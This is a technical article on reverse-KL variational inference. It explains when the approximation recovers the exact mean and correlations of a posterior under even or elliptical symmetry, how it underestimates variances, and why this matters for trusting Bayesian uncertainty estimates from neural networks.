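# Mean and scale in reverse-KL variational inference, and how far to trust Bayesian uncertainty from large neural networks

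## What variational inference approximates, and the two ways it can be misspecified

Variational inference approximates probability distributions that are impractical to compute. It is used mainly in Bayesian statistics, where the distribution describes which values of a model's parameters are plausible given the data. A statistician picks a simple family of distributions, such as the Gaussians, and searches it for the member closest to the target distribution. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, trace the method to two separate lines of work that began with neural networks, one started by Peterson and Anderson in 1987 and the other by Hinton and van Camp in 1993. The family rarely contains the target, so the approximation usually has some error. Theorems published since 2024 show that for targets with certain symmetries, the approximation still gets the centre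 and the correlations exactly right, but its overall spread can be off by any factor.

### The posterior and the predictive distribution

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the parameters w before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data D under a given setting of the parameters. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

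The left-hand side is the posterior. For a neural network, w is the full list of weights and biases, so the posterior is a distribution over all the networks that remain plausible given the data. The denominator p(D) is called the evidence, or marginal likelihood.

Few people care about an individual weight in a network. They care about outputs, and a Bayesian prediction for a new input x averages the outputs of every candidate network in proportion to its posterior probability:

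p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This average is the predictive distribution. Ordinary training keeps a single w and discards the alternatives, including those that fit the data just as well but predict differently for x.

A user of a large model would want to know about that disagreement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", applies the argument to safety. Suppose two explanations fit the observations equally well, but only one predicts that an action is harmful. Averaging over both gives a substantial probability of harm, whereas a system that uses only one explanation will report either near-certain harm or none. The proposal therefore makes an approximate predictive distribution the core of its design and proposes obtaining it with variational methods, though researchers had tried these only on small,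 domain-specific theories.

Uncertainty estimates are also needed for more everyday decisions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ask when an operator should trust a language model that acts over many steps, and when the system should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. On traces from four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. This does not show that a Bayesian treatment would do better, but it explains the appeal of an uncertainty estimate that does not depend on the model's own report. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, argue for Bayesian methods more generally, against a research culture that mostly rewards predictive accuracy.

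### Why nobody can compute either one exactly

The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to evaluate at any single w by running the network over the data and multiplying the likelihood by the prior. The denominator, called the evidence, is an integral over all w, and it is hard to compute even for modest models. Blei and colleagues give the example of a mixture model that sorts n data points into K clusters, where the evidence becomes a sum of K^n terms, one for every possible assignment of points to clusters. Three clusters and a hundred points give about 5 × 10^47 terms. For a neural network the integral has no closed form, and a numerical grid with only ten values per weight would need 10^d evaluations for d weights. The predictive distribution is also hard to compute, since it is an integral against the same posterior.

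A posterior that cannot be computed exactly can still be sampled. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds a random walk over parameter settings that, run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule. Averaging the predictions of the visited networks then approximates the predictive integral. The historical objection to MCMC was the amount of computation it requires. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran a high-quality sampler on modern image and text classifiers using 512 of Google's TPUv3 devices, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

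Samplers that need less computation have changed that picture a good deal. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, collect results for networks with 11 million to 73 million parameters, and for a Llama 3 language model in which 218 million of the 8 billion parameters were sampled. They argue that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as much computation as the optimisation that came before it. They also list adequate exploration of the posterior among the field's unsolved problems, so a chain that runs at this scale may still miss parts of the posterior. Variational inference remains in use because it is fast and simple to implement, and because it produces a compact formula instead of a large set of stored networks.

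### Turning inference into optimisation

Variational inference needs a measure of how far a candidate q is from the posterior. The usual choice is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(q||p) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(w | D) ],

where E_q means an average over w drawn from q. It is zero when q and the posterior coincide and positive otherwise. As written it is useless, because it contains the posterior. Substituting p(w | D) = p(D, w) / p(D) repairs this:

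KL(q||p) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(D, w) ] + log p(D) = log p(D) − ELBO(q),

with ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(D, w) − log q(w) ].

The term log p(D) is intractable, but it is the same for every q, so minimising KL(q||p) is equivalent to maximising ELBO(q). The ELBO needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule, which is computable, and a program can estimate it by drawing a few samples of w from q. Because the KL divergence is never negative, ELBO(q) never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the "evidence lower bound". Splitting the joint probability into likelihood and prior turns the ELBO into the expected log-likelihood under q minus KL(q||prior). The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises moving q away from the prior.

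By the same identity, the error of the approximation is the gap between the bound and log p(D). The optimiser computes the bound but not this gap, so its convergence is no evidence that q is close to the posterior.

### Reverse and forward KL on two peaks

The divergence is not symmetric. The forward version, KL(p||q) = E_p[ log p − log q ], averages under the target instead of the approximation. The effect is easiest to see when the target has two peaks. Let p be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and let q be a single Gaussian.

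Forward KL becomes large wherever p has mass and q has almost none, so q has to cover both peaks. The Gaussian that minimizes it has the same mean and variance as the whole target, here 0 and 10. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls this "mean-seeking" behaviour. The drawback is that the fitted density is highest at 0, between the peaks, where p has almost no mass.

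That broad Gaussian does badly under reverse KL because it often draws points in the valley between the peaks, where the target's density is low. At 0, q has density 0.126 and the target has 0.0044, a log-ratio of about 3.3. The divergence is roughly 0.94. A Gaussian of variance 1 centered on the right-hand peak does better. The target is at least half as high as q everywhere, so the log-ratio, and therefore the divergence, is at most log 2, about 0.69. Missing the other peak adds almost nothing, because q almost never draws a point there. By symmetry, a Gaussian on the left-hand peak does equally well. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes these single-peak fits as local optima and the broad forward-KL solution as typically a saddle or a local maximum of the reverse problem.

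The textbook summary that "reverse KL is mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak) is true only when the peaks are well apart. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted a Gaussian to two unit-variance peaks at varying distances, starting the optimiser on one peak to favour mode-seeking. When the peaks were less than about 5 apart, the fit still moved to the midpoint, with a variance larger than that of either peak.

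Restricting q to independent parameters makes the collapse harder to escape. If the target has peaks at (−m, −m) and (m, m) in the plane, an approximation that treats the coordinates as independent and gives each of them both values must also put mass at (m, −m) and (−m, m), where the target has almost none. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove that every optimal fit of this kind concentrates on one component once the two are far enough apart in at least two coordinates. In their illustration with m = 3, the peak the fit ended on depended on the starting point. When the components do not overlap at all, keeping only the one with weight w gives a reverse KL divergence of exactly −log w, which is again log 2 for equal peaks.

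Losing a peak matters if the two peaks represent different explanations of the data, because dropping one produces the overconfidence that Bayesian averaging was meant to prevent. In a neural network, though, the peaks may represent the same function with its hidden units relabelled, in which case dropping one loses nothing useful for prediction.

### Families, symmetries and three matrices

The theorems about recovery concern approximations from a location-scale family. Start from one base density q₀ in d dimensions, shift it by a vector ν and stretch it linearly with a positive-definite matrix S:

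q(w) = |S|^(−1/2) q₀( S^(−1/2)(w − ν) ).

Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy distributions all form such families. A factorised, or mean-field, approximation treats the parameters as independent, so q(w) = q₁(w₁) q₂(w₂) … q_d(w_d). For a Gaussian, this makes S diagonal. With a million weights, that reduces the number of variational parameters from about 5 × 10^11 to two million.

*Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2025) defines two symmetries that a target density can have. A density has even symmetry about a point μ if p(μ + ζ) = p(μ − ζ) for every displacement ζ. Its mean, if it exists, is then μ. A density has elliptical symmetry about μ if its value at w depends only on (w − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (w − μ) for some positive-definite matrix M, so that its contours are ellipsoids of one common shape. Every elliptical density is even, but the converse is false.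 The two-peaked target above, for example, is even about 0, but in the plane its contours are not ellipses. Its mean is 0, yet the reverse-KL fit sits near 3 or −3. Even symmetry alone therefore does not guarantee that the fit recovers the mean, and the theorems add conditions on the target's shape that exclude cases like this one.

M is the scale matrix, and it is easy to mistake for the covariance matrix. Multiplying M by any positive number leaves the ellipses unchanged, so the shape of the contours fixes M only up to a common factor. The correlations survive this ambiguity:

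corr(wᵢ, wⱼ) = Mᵢⱼ / √(Mᵢᵢ Mⱼⱼ).

If M has diagonal entries 4 and 9 and off-diagonal entry 3, the correlation is 3 / (2 × 3) = 0.5 and the second variance is 9/4 times the first. Multiplying every entry by ten changes neither the correlation nor the ratio. The variances also depend on how fast the density falls off along a ray from the centre. With the standard parametrisation, a Gaussian has covariance M, a Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom has 1.25 M, and one with 3 degrees of freedom has 3 M. A Cauchy distribution has a centre and a scale matrix but no covariance. An approximation with the wrong tails can therefore have the right M and the wrong variances. Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025), in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference in the Presence of Even and Elliptical Symmetry*, warn that the missing factor "may be arbitrarily small or large".

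### A wrong family and a wrong model

Family misspecification means that the chosen family does not contain the posterior. A small case is a posterior over two weights a and b that is Gaussian with mean 0, variances 1 and correlation 0.9, approximated by a factorised Gaussian. Write Σ for the posterior's covariance and v₁, v₂ for the variances of q. With the means matched, and up to constants, the reverse KL is

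½ [ v₁ (Σ⁻¹)₁₁ + v₂ (Σ⁻¹)₂₂ − log v₁ − log v₂ ].

Setting the derivatives to zero gives vᵢ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 here. The fit has the right mean but less than a fifth of the right variance. It matches the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance), which measure how tightly the posterior constrains one weight when the other is held fixed. Forward KL would have given the correct variances of 1, as Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) explain in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*.

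Model misspecification means that the likelihood or the prior is wrong, so even the exact posterior is based on the wrong model. Suppose an analyst treats n measurements as Gaussian with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is Gaussian with variance 1/n. Variational inference with a Gaussian family recovers this posterior exactly, so KL(q||p) is zero. But the sample average actually has variance 4/n, so the analyst's 95% intervals contain the true mean only about 67% of the time, and a better approximation cannot fix this.

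*Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) measures the two faults separately by comparing predictive distributions. Model error is the distance from the exact predictive distribution to the true data-generating density, and approximation error is the distance from the variational predictive distribution to the exact one. Comparing the variational approximation with a long MCMC run can detect only the approximation error.

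### What "correct mean and scale" can refer to

A claim that variational inference "gets the mean right" may refer to the centre of q or to the average prediction. "Scale" is even more ambiguous, since it can refer to the scale matrix and the correlations it fixes, to the variances, or to the spread of the predictions. An approximation can get one of these right and another wrong, even in the two-weight example. Let a and b be the weights of a linear network whose output for the input 1 is ab.

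| Quantity | Exact posterior | Factorised fit, reverse KL | Factorised fit, forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of (a, b) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Correlation of a and b | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Mean of the output ab | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of ab | 1.35 | 0.19 | 1 |

Both fits have exactly the right centre but the wrong average prediction. The output is a product, so its mean depends on how a and b vary together, which a factorised approximation cannot represent. In a model that is linear in its weights, the correct centre would give the correct mean output, though the spread of the output would still depend on the variances and correlations.

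## When the mean is recovered exactly

A reverse-KL fit can have exactly the right centre even when everything else about it is wrong. Margossian and Saul (AISTATS 2025) proved a theorem that gives conditions for this. Suppose the target p is even-symmetric about μ, and the candidates are the shifts q_ν(w) = q₀(w − ν) of a base density q₀ that is even about 0. Then, under mild smoothness conditions, KL(q_ν||p) has a stationary point at ν = μ. If log p is also concave, and strictly concave somewhere, μ is the unique minimiser.

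Symmetry alone makes the centre a stationary point, which could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Adding log-concavity makes it the only minimum. Neither claim requires q₀ to resemble p, so the fit may have the wrong tails or treat strongly dependent parameters as independent.

### Why the gradient vanishes at the centre

Write w = ν + ζ, so that ζ is the displacement from the centre of q. Under q_ν this displacement has density q₀ whatever ν is, and the divergence becomes

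KL(q_ν||p) = ∫ q₀(ζ) log q₀(ζ) dζ − ∫ q₀(ζ) log p(ν + ζ) dζ.

The first integral does not contain ν, because shifting a density leaves its entropy alone. Differentiating the second gives

∇_ν KL = − ∫ q₀(ζ) ∇log p(ν + ζ) dζ,

which is minus the slope of the log target, averaged over q. Now set ν = μ. Even symmetry means that log p has the same height at μ + ζ and μ − ζ, so its slopes at those two points are equal and opposite. The base density gives the two points equal weight. Their contributions cancel, and since this holds for every pair, the whole integral is zero. In other words, the integrand is an odd function, and an odd function integrates to zero. A skewed target breaks the pairing, and the fitted mean then generally drifts away from the true one.

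The argument still holds if we stretch q₀ with a scale matrix S, because the stretched density remains even. The gradient with respect to ν is therefore zero at ν = μ for every S, including the diagonal matrices of a factorised Gaussian.

### What log-concavity adds

If p is log-concave, −log p(ν + ζ) is convex in ν for any fixed ζ. An average of convex functions is convex, so KL(q_ν||p) is convex in ν and any stationary point is a global minimum. The minimum is unique if log p is strictly concave somewhere and q puts mass everywhere, as a Gaussian does. The mean is also recovered when ν and S are optimised jointly, because if the best pair had ν ≠ μ, moving the centre to μ and keeping the same S would lower the divergence.

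A one-dimensional case shows both steps. Let the target be the Laplace density ½e^(−|w|) and let q be a Gaussian with mean ν and variance 1. Up to a constant, the divergence is E|ν + Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable. Its derivative is 2Φ(ν) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and this is zero only at ν = 0. At ν = 0.5 the derivative is 0.38, so gradient descent moves ν back towards 0. The best q therefore has exactly the target's mean, even though no Gaussian has the sharp peak or the exponential tails of a Laplace density.

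Many common statistical models have log-concave posteriors, including logistic regression and linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, both with a Gaussian prior. The logistic regression posterior is not usually even, so it usually satisfies only half of the theorem's conditions. Neural networks with hidden layers generally do not have log-concave posteriors.

### Heavy tails

Log-concavity also excludes every target with heavy tails. For a Student-t density with k degrees of freedom, the curvature of −log p at t is

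(k + 1)(k − t²) / (k + t²)²,

which turns negative once |t| exceeds √k. With 5 degrees of freedom this happens at about 2.24, well within the range where the density still has appreciable mass. The convexity argument therefore fails for Student-t targets. Margossian and Saul nonetheless used such targets as examples, and the fits did find the right mean, but their own uniqueness result does not explain why.

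The explanation came in *Generalized Guarantees*, which Margossian and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and last revised in November 2026. They replace log-concavity with unimodality, which only requires the density to fall strictly along every ray from the centre. But they also require p to have elliptical symmetry and q to come from an elliptical location-scale family whose members are also strictly unimodal. Under these conditions, μ is the only stationary point in ν for any scale matrix S.

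Their proof pairs points by reflection, and for the reverse KL it is short. Measure positions from the true centre, x = w − μ, and let δ = ν − μ be the error in the fitted centre. For an elliptical target with scale matrix M, the slope of the log density is −k(x) M⁻¹x. The factor k(x) is positive because the density falls outwards, and it takes the same value at x and −x. Move the centre of q in the direction M S⁻¹δ. The divergence then changes at the rate

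∫ q(μ + x) k(x) xᵀS⁻¹δ dx.

The factor k(x) is the same at x and −x, while xᵀS⁻¹δ changes sign. But q is larger at the point where xᵀS⁻¹δ is positive, because that point is nearer to q's centre in q's own elliptical distance. So if δ ≠ 0, each pair contributes a positive amount and the rate of change cannot be zero. The argument uses unimodality twice, to make k(x) positive and to order the two values of q. If the target had peaks away from μ, k(x) would be negative in places and the pairs could cancel.

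Essentially the same pairing works for a much larger class of objectives. An f-divergence has the form E_q[f(p/q)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = −log t gives the reverse KL, and f(t) = t log t gives the forward KL. Margossian and colleagues prove their result for every f-divergence with strictly convex f. They also checked it by grid search, fitting factorised Gaussians to a two-dimensional Student-t target with 5 degrees of freedom and correlation 0.7. Every divergence they tried gave the exact mean, including the total variation distance, which the theorem does not cover because its f is not strictly convex.

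Margossian and Saul's older theorem covers some cases that the newer elliptical theorem does not. A product of independent Laplace densities is even and log-concave, so their result applies, but it is not elliptical because its contours in the plane are diamond-shaped. The choice of approximating family can also rule out the newer theorem. The Gaussian is the only elliptical distribution with independent coordinates, so a factorised Laplace or Student-t approximation falls outside the elliptical theorem, although Margossian and Saul's still covers it when the target is log-concave.

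### Symmetry in some directions only

Hierarchical models often produce targets that are symmetric in some coordinates and lopsided in others. The standard example is Neal's funnel, named after the statistician Radford Neal. Suppose each school in a study has its own effect θ, and the logarithm τ of the spread between schools is itself unknown. A simple prior is

τ ~ N(0, 1), θ given τ ~ N(0, e^(2τ)).

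θ must lie close to zero when τ is very negative, but it can take almost any value when τ is large. The joint density is therefore a funnel. It is neither log-concave nor elliptical, but it is symmetric in θ for any fixed τ.

Margossian and colleagues show that this is enough for the mean of θ. The reverse KL splits into two parts,

KL(q||p) = KL(q(τ)||p(τ)) + E_q(τ)[ KL(q(θ|τ) || p(θ|τ)) ].

At each τ, the inner divergence compares two distributions of θ alone, and by the elliptical theorem it is smallest when q has the correct conditional centre. A single q has to match that centre at every τ. A Gaussian q can do this in the funnel, because its conditional centre is a linear function of τ and the true centre is the constant 0. The general theorem also allows the true centre to vary linearly with τ, provided that the conditional scale matrix stays the same. If the slope is not zero, an error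 in the mean of τ causes an error in the mean of θ. For example, if the conditional centre is 2τ, a fit that misplaces the mean of τ by 0.3 misplaces the mean of θ by 0.6.

For the funnel one can finish the calculation by hand. The best Gaussian has θ centred at 0 and uncorrelated with τ. Let a and s² be the fitted mean and variance of τ. After optimising over the variance of θ, and dropping constants, the divergence is

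a²/2 + 3s²/2 − log s.

The minimum is at a = 0, so the fit also gets the mean of τ right, even though the target has no symmetry in τ. Margossian and colleagues saw this in a numerical experiment on a four-dimensional funnel and noted that their theory neither predicts nor contradicts it. In the Gaussian case, it happens because a appears linearly in two terms, which cancel. But the fit gives τ a variance of 1/3 instead of 1.

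Conditioning on data usually breaks the symmetry. Suppose we observe y, which is θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The mean of θ given τ then becomes y e^(2τ)/(1 + e^(2τ)). Unless y is 0, this is an S-shaped function of τ, which no Gaussian q can match exactly. The guarantee therefore holds for the funnel as a prior, but not in general for the posterior that a statistician wants to approximate.

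### Invariance without calculus

Each of these results assumes a particular symmetry and concerns a particular statistic. In *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026) found a shared mechanism that uses no derivatives.

Let g be an invertible transformation of the parameter space, such as a reflection, and write gp for the distribution of g(w) when w follows p. Applying g to both distributions only relabels the points, so KL(gq||gp) = KL(q||p). Suppose that the target is invariant, gp = p, and that the family is stable, so that gq belongs to the family whenever q does. If q* is a best fit, then

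KL(gq*||p) = KL(gq*||gp) = KL(q*||p),

and gq* is a best fit too. If there is only one best fit, gq* and q* must be the same distribution, which means that the fit has inherited the target's symmetry.

To get from the symmetry of a distribution to the value of a statistic, the theorem requires that the statistic of gq depend only on the statistic of q. The mean meets this requirement under a reflection about μ, which sends a mean of a to 2μ − a. Marks and colleagues define the fixed set as the values that every transformation in the symmetry group leaves unchanged. The statistics of the target and the fit must both lie in this set. For the reflection, 2μ − a = a only when a = μ, so both means must equal μ.

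When the fixed set has more than one member, invariance guarantees only partial recovery of the mean. The funnel is unchanged when θ becomes −θ, and this transformation fixes every mean of the form (θ, τ) = (0, t). So if the best fit is unique, invariance implies that its mean for θ is 0 but doesn't determine its mean for τ.

To be this general, the theorem assumes a unique minimiser instead of proving that there is one. Log-concavity and elliptical unimodality are conditions that can guarantee uniqueness. Without it, we can conclude only that the set of best fits is symmetric as a whole. For example, a target with two well-separated, equal peaks has one best fit on each peak, and reflection swaps them. Permuting the hidden units of a neural network likewise turns one good fit into another.

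Marks and colleagues give an example on the sphere in which uniqueness is lost at an exact point. The target is a density over unit vectors x in three dimensions, proportional to exp(t − ηt²), where t = uᵀx and u is a fixed direction. Rotating the sphere about u leaves this density unchanged. The family is von Mises–Fisher, roughly the sphere's version of the Gaussian, with density proportional to exp(κνᵀx), where ν is the mean direction and κ the concentration, here fixed at 2.5. Rotational symmetry would have the fitted axis agree with u. The reverse KL depends on ν only through c = uᵀν, the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true directions:

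KL = 0.264 η c² − 0.614 c + constant.

If c could take any value, the minimum would be at c = 1.163/η. But c is a cosine and cannot exceed 1, so when η is at most 1.163, as with η = 1, the best value is c = 1 and the fit points exactly along u. When η is larger, the minimum is at a value of c below 1. For η = 2 it is at c = 0.58, so every ν on a circle about 54 degrees from u fits equally well, and none has the right axis.

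The target changes shape well before that. Once η exceeds one half, its density is highest at t = 1/(2η), so at η = 1 the peak is a ring 60 degrees from u. The fitted distribution is broad enough to be centered on the axis and still overlap the ring on all sides.

### Two Gaussians moving apart

The same thing happens on the real line, where one can follow the failure step by step. Take the equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians from the previous section, now centred at −m and m, and let q be a Gaussian with mean ν and variance 1. Multiplying out the two exponentials gives, up to a constant,

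log p(w) = −w²/2 + log cosh(mw),

and therefore

KL(ν) = ν²/2 − E[ log cosh(m(ν + Z)) ] + constant.

The derivative is ν − m E[tanh(m(ν + Z))]. At ν = 0 it vanishes, because tanh is odd and Z is symmetric, just as the general proof requires. Differentiating again gives the curvature at the centre,

KL″(0) = 1 − m² E[ sech²(mZ) ].

The 1 comes from the Gaussian envelope −w²/2, which holds q at the centre. The other term comes from the two peaks and grows as they separate.

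| m | Shape of the target | KL″(0) | The centre is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one flat-topped peak | 0.39 | the unique minimum |
| 1.46 | two peaks | 0.00 | the unique minimum, but only just |
| 2 | two peaks | −0.46 | a local maximum |
| 3 | two peaks | −1.29 | a local maximum |
| 10 | two peaks | about −7 | a local maximum |

For large m the curvature at the centre is close to 1 − 0.8m, so the centre becomes a sharper maximum of the divergence as m grows. The average of sech²(m(ν + Z)) is largest at ν = 0, so the curvature is smallest there. Below the sign change near m = 1.46, the curvature is therefore positive everywhere and the divergence is convex. Above it, the divergence has exactly two minima, one on each side of the centre. At m = 3 these are the single-peak fits described earlier.

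This mixture is log-concave and has a single peak exactly when m ≤ 1. For m between 1 and 1.46, the target has two peaks and neither uniqueness theorem applies, but the fit still recovers the mean. The published conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

The threshold also depends on the width of q. Here the centre stops being a minimum when the peaks are about 2.9 apart. Gelberg and colleagues let the variance adapt and found midpoint fits up to a separation of about 5. A wider q averages over both peaks, which weakens the sech² term and keeps the centre a minimum at larger separations.

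The failure is easy to miss in practice. An optimiser with exact gradients that starts at ν = 0 will stay there because the gradient is zero, so it returns the right mean even though it is at a local maximum of its own objective. With noisy gradients, which most software uses, it will soon move towards one peak or the other.

### Putting the condition on the family

In all of the uniqueness results for reverse KL, someone has to know something about the shape of p, and p is the distribution that nobody can compute. Zellinger and Vergari (2026), in *Even More Guarantees for Variational Inference in the Presence of Symmetries*, shift most of the burden to q, which the analyst chooses. They do it by changing the divergence. With the scale matrix fixed, the forward KL is

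KL(p||q_ν) = − ∫ p(w) log q₀( S^(−1/2)(w − ν) ) dw + constant.

Now ν appears inside log q₀ instead of log p. If −log q₀ is strictly convex, the divergence is strictly convex in ν. For a target p that is even about μ, the minimum at μ is then unique, however many peaks p has.

For a Gaussian family, the theorem adds nothing to the mean-matching already described, which needs no symmetry. It is more useful for other families, and Zellinger and Vergari's examples show how the choice of family matters. Their target puts half its mass uniformly on [−9, −3] and half on [3, 9], so its mean of 0 lies in a gap where the density is zero. The forward KL has a unique minimum at 0 for a Gaussian family, but for a Laplace family it is the same for every ν between −3 and 3. This is because −log q₀ for a Laplace density is the absolute distance, up to constants, and moving ν within the gap brings it closer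 to one half of the mass by exactly as much as it takes it away from the other.

Moving 1% of the mass into a small interval around 0 breaks the tie, and the Laplace family then has its unique minimum at the mean. Zellinger and Vergari prove more generally that −log q₀ need not be strictly convex, only convex, if it increases strictly with distance from the origin and the target has some mass around its centre. A Student-t family with 5 degrees of freedom also fails on this second target. The divergence has a local maximum at 0 because nearly all the mass lies more than 2.24 from the centre, where −log q₀ is concave. So heavy tails in an elliptically symmetric target cause no trouble for a reverse-KL fit, but heavy tails in the approximating family can ruin a forward-KL fit.

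Zellinger and Vergari extend the argument to α-divergences, a one-parameter group of objectives with reverse KL as the limit at α = 0 and forward KL as the limit at α = 1. The function that has to be convex is now

q₀^(1−α) / (α(α − 1)).

For a Gaussian q₀ and α above 1, this is a positive multiple of exp((α − 1)z²/2), which is strictly convex. For α between 0 and 1, it is an upside-down bell curve, which is convex near the middle but not in the tails. The experimental results split the same way. On the target with the gap, a Gaussian family recovered the mean at α = 1.1 but had a local maximum at the mean at α = 0.3. On the target with extra mass at the centre, a Laplace family recovered the mean at α = 1.1 but not at α = 0.7.

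None of this helps someone minimising the reverse KL, and the divergences it does cover are hard to minimise. Estimating the forward KL requires draws from p, the distribution that variational inference is supposed to replace. One can reweight draws from q instead, but in high dimensions a few draws tend to carry almost all the weight. Zellinger and Vergari also assume that the divergence is finite, which can fail for α above 1. If the target is a Student-t and q is Gaussian, p/q grows so fast in the tails that the α-divergence is infinite for every α above 1, so it cannot be minimised. Margossian and colleagues acknowledge that conditions on q₀ are generally preferable to conditions on p, but object that the common settings of variational inference rarely satisfy these particular conditions. Their own theorems also cover the other f-divergences, but they ran only the reverse KL on their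 range of Bayesian models because they had no reliable way to minimise the others.

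## What happens to correlations and variances

A fit can have the right mean but the wrong correlations and variances. If the family allows a full scale matrix and the target is elliptical, the reverse-KL fit also gets every correlation exactly right, but its variances may all be wrong by the same factor. A factorised family cannot represent correlations, and on a Gaussian target with correlated parameters, the fitted variances are also too small.

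### Why the fit has the right correlations

Margossian and Saul proved a theorem on correlations alongside their theorem on the mean. Suppose the target p is elliptically symmetric about μ with scale matrix M, and log p is concave, and strictly concave somewhere. Suppose also that the base density q₀ is spherically symmetric, meaning it depends only on the distance from the origin, and that S can be any positive-definite matrix. Then KL(q||p) has a unique minimiser, with ν = μ and S = γ²M for some γ > 0. The factor γ² cancels in the correlations, so those computed from S equal the target's.

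The proof is easiest in the coordinates x = M^(−1/2)(w − μ), where the target's contours are spheres and its log density is f(‖x‖) for some function f. The change of coordinates leaves the KL divergence alone. By the theorem on the mean, the best q is centred at the origin, so a draw from it has the form x = Jζ, where ζ has density q₀ and J is a positive-definite matrix. Then

KL = −log|J| − E[ f(‖Jζ‖) ] + constant,

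and the theorem amounts to the claim that the best J is γI, a multiple of the identity matrix. At J = γI the gradient is

−γ⁻¹ I − E[ f′(γ‖ζ‖) ζζᵀ / ‖ζ‖ ].

Entry (i, j) of the expectation averages ζᵢζⱼ times a function of the length of ζ. Flipping the sign of ζᵢ changes neither the length nor the density q₀, but it reverses the sign of ζᵢζⱼ, so every off-diagonal entry is zero. Swapping ζᵢ and ζⱼ shows that the diagonal entries are all equal. The whole gradient is therefore a multiple of the identity, and setting it to zero leaves one equation for one unknown. With R = ‖ζ‖, taking the trace gives

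d = −E[ γR f′(γR) ].

When p is log-concave, the right-hand side rises from zero without limit as γ grows, so exactly one γ solves the equation. The divergence is also strictly convex in J, so this solution is the only minimum.

For Student-t targets, which are not log-concave, the result comes from *Generalized Guarantees*, where Margossian and colleagues keep the conditions of their theorem on the mean and add a mild one on the tails, which even a Cauchy density meets. Any stationary point then has S = γ²M. For the reverse KL, a swapping argument shows why. Rotate the axes so that J is diagonal, with entries s₁, …, s_d, and write the slope of the log target as −h(x)x, where h is positive because the density falls outwards. Setting the derivative with respect to each sᵢ to zero gives

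E_q[ h(x) xᵢ² ] = 1 for every i.

Suppose s₁ were larger than s₂. Swapping a point's first two coordinates leaves h unchanged, but q is higher at whichever of the two points has its larger coordinate along the wider axis. The average of h(x)x₁² would then exceed the average of h(x)x₂², so they could not both equal 1. Therefore all the sᵢ are equal.

### Correlations when only some coordinates are symmetric

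The same paper extends the result to targets like Neal's funnel, which are symmetric in only some coordinates. Let θ now be a vector of effects with scale matrix e^(2τ)M given τ. The best Gaussian fit recovers the correlations within θ, even though the funnel as a whole is far from elliptical.

This holds because the centre of θ is the same for every τ. If the centre instead moves linearly with τ, the theorem guarantees only the correlations of θ given τ. The overall correlations also depend on the variance of τ, which the fit can get wrong. For example, let τ be standard normal and let two effects be independent given τ, each with mean τ and variance e^(2τ). Their true correlation is 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. The best Gaussian fit gives τ a variance of only 1/5 and each effect a conditional variance of 0.67, so the correlation between the effects is 0.23 under the fit.

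### How far off the variances can be

The theorem does not bound γ² in either direction, and a Gaussian fit to a Student-t target shows how much that can matter. For k degrees of freedom in d dimensions, with the standard parametrisation,

f(r) = −½(k + d) log(1 + r²/k) + constant.

Substituting this into the equation for γ, and writing s for γ, gives

d = (k + d) E[ s²R² / (k + s²R²) ],

where R² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. A little algebra turns this into

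E[ 1 / (k + s²R²) ] = 1 / (k + d).

The left-hand side falls as s² grows, so there is exactly one solution. Because 1/(k + y) is convex in y, Jensen's inequality implies that s² is at least 1. In high dimensions, R²/d is almost always close to 1, so s² tends to 1. The fitted covariance therefore tends to M, while the true covariance is k/(k − 2) times M. The table gives the fitted variance as a share of the true variance.

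| Degrees of freedom k | True covariance | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 | Limit for large d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.25 M | 95% | 88% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 3 M | 53% | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| 2.1 | 21 M | 9% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The limit is (k − 2)/k, which goes to 0 as k approaches 2. All the correlations stay exact. Margossian and Saul saw the same pattern numerically when they fitted Gaussians to ten-dimensional Student-t targets whose variables all had correlation 0.9. The fitted scale matrix was a multiple of M, and the multiple changed with k.

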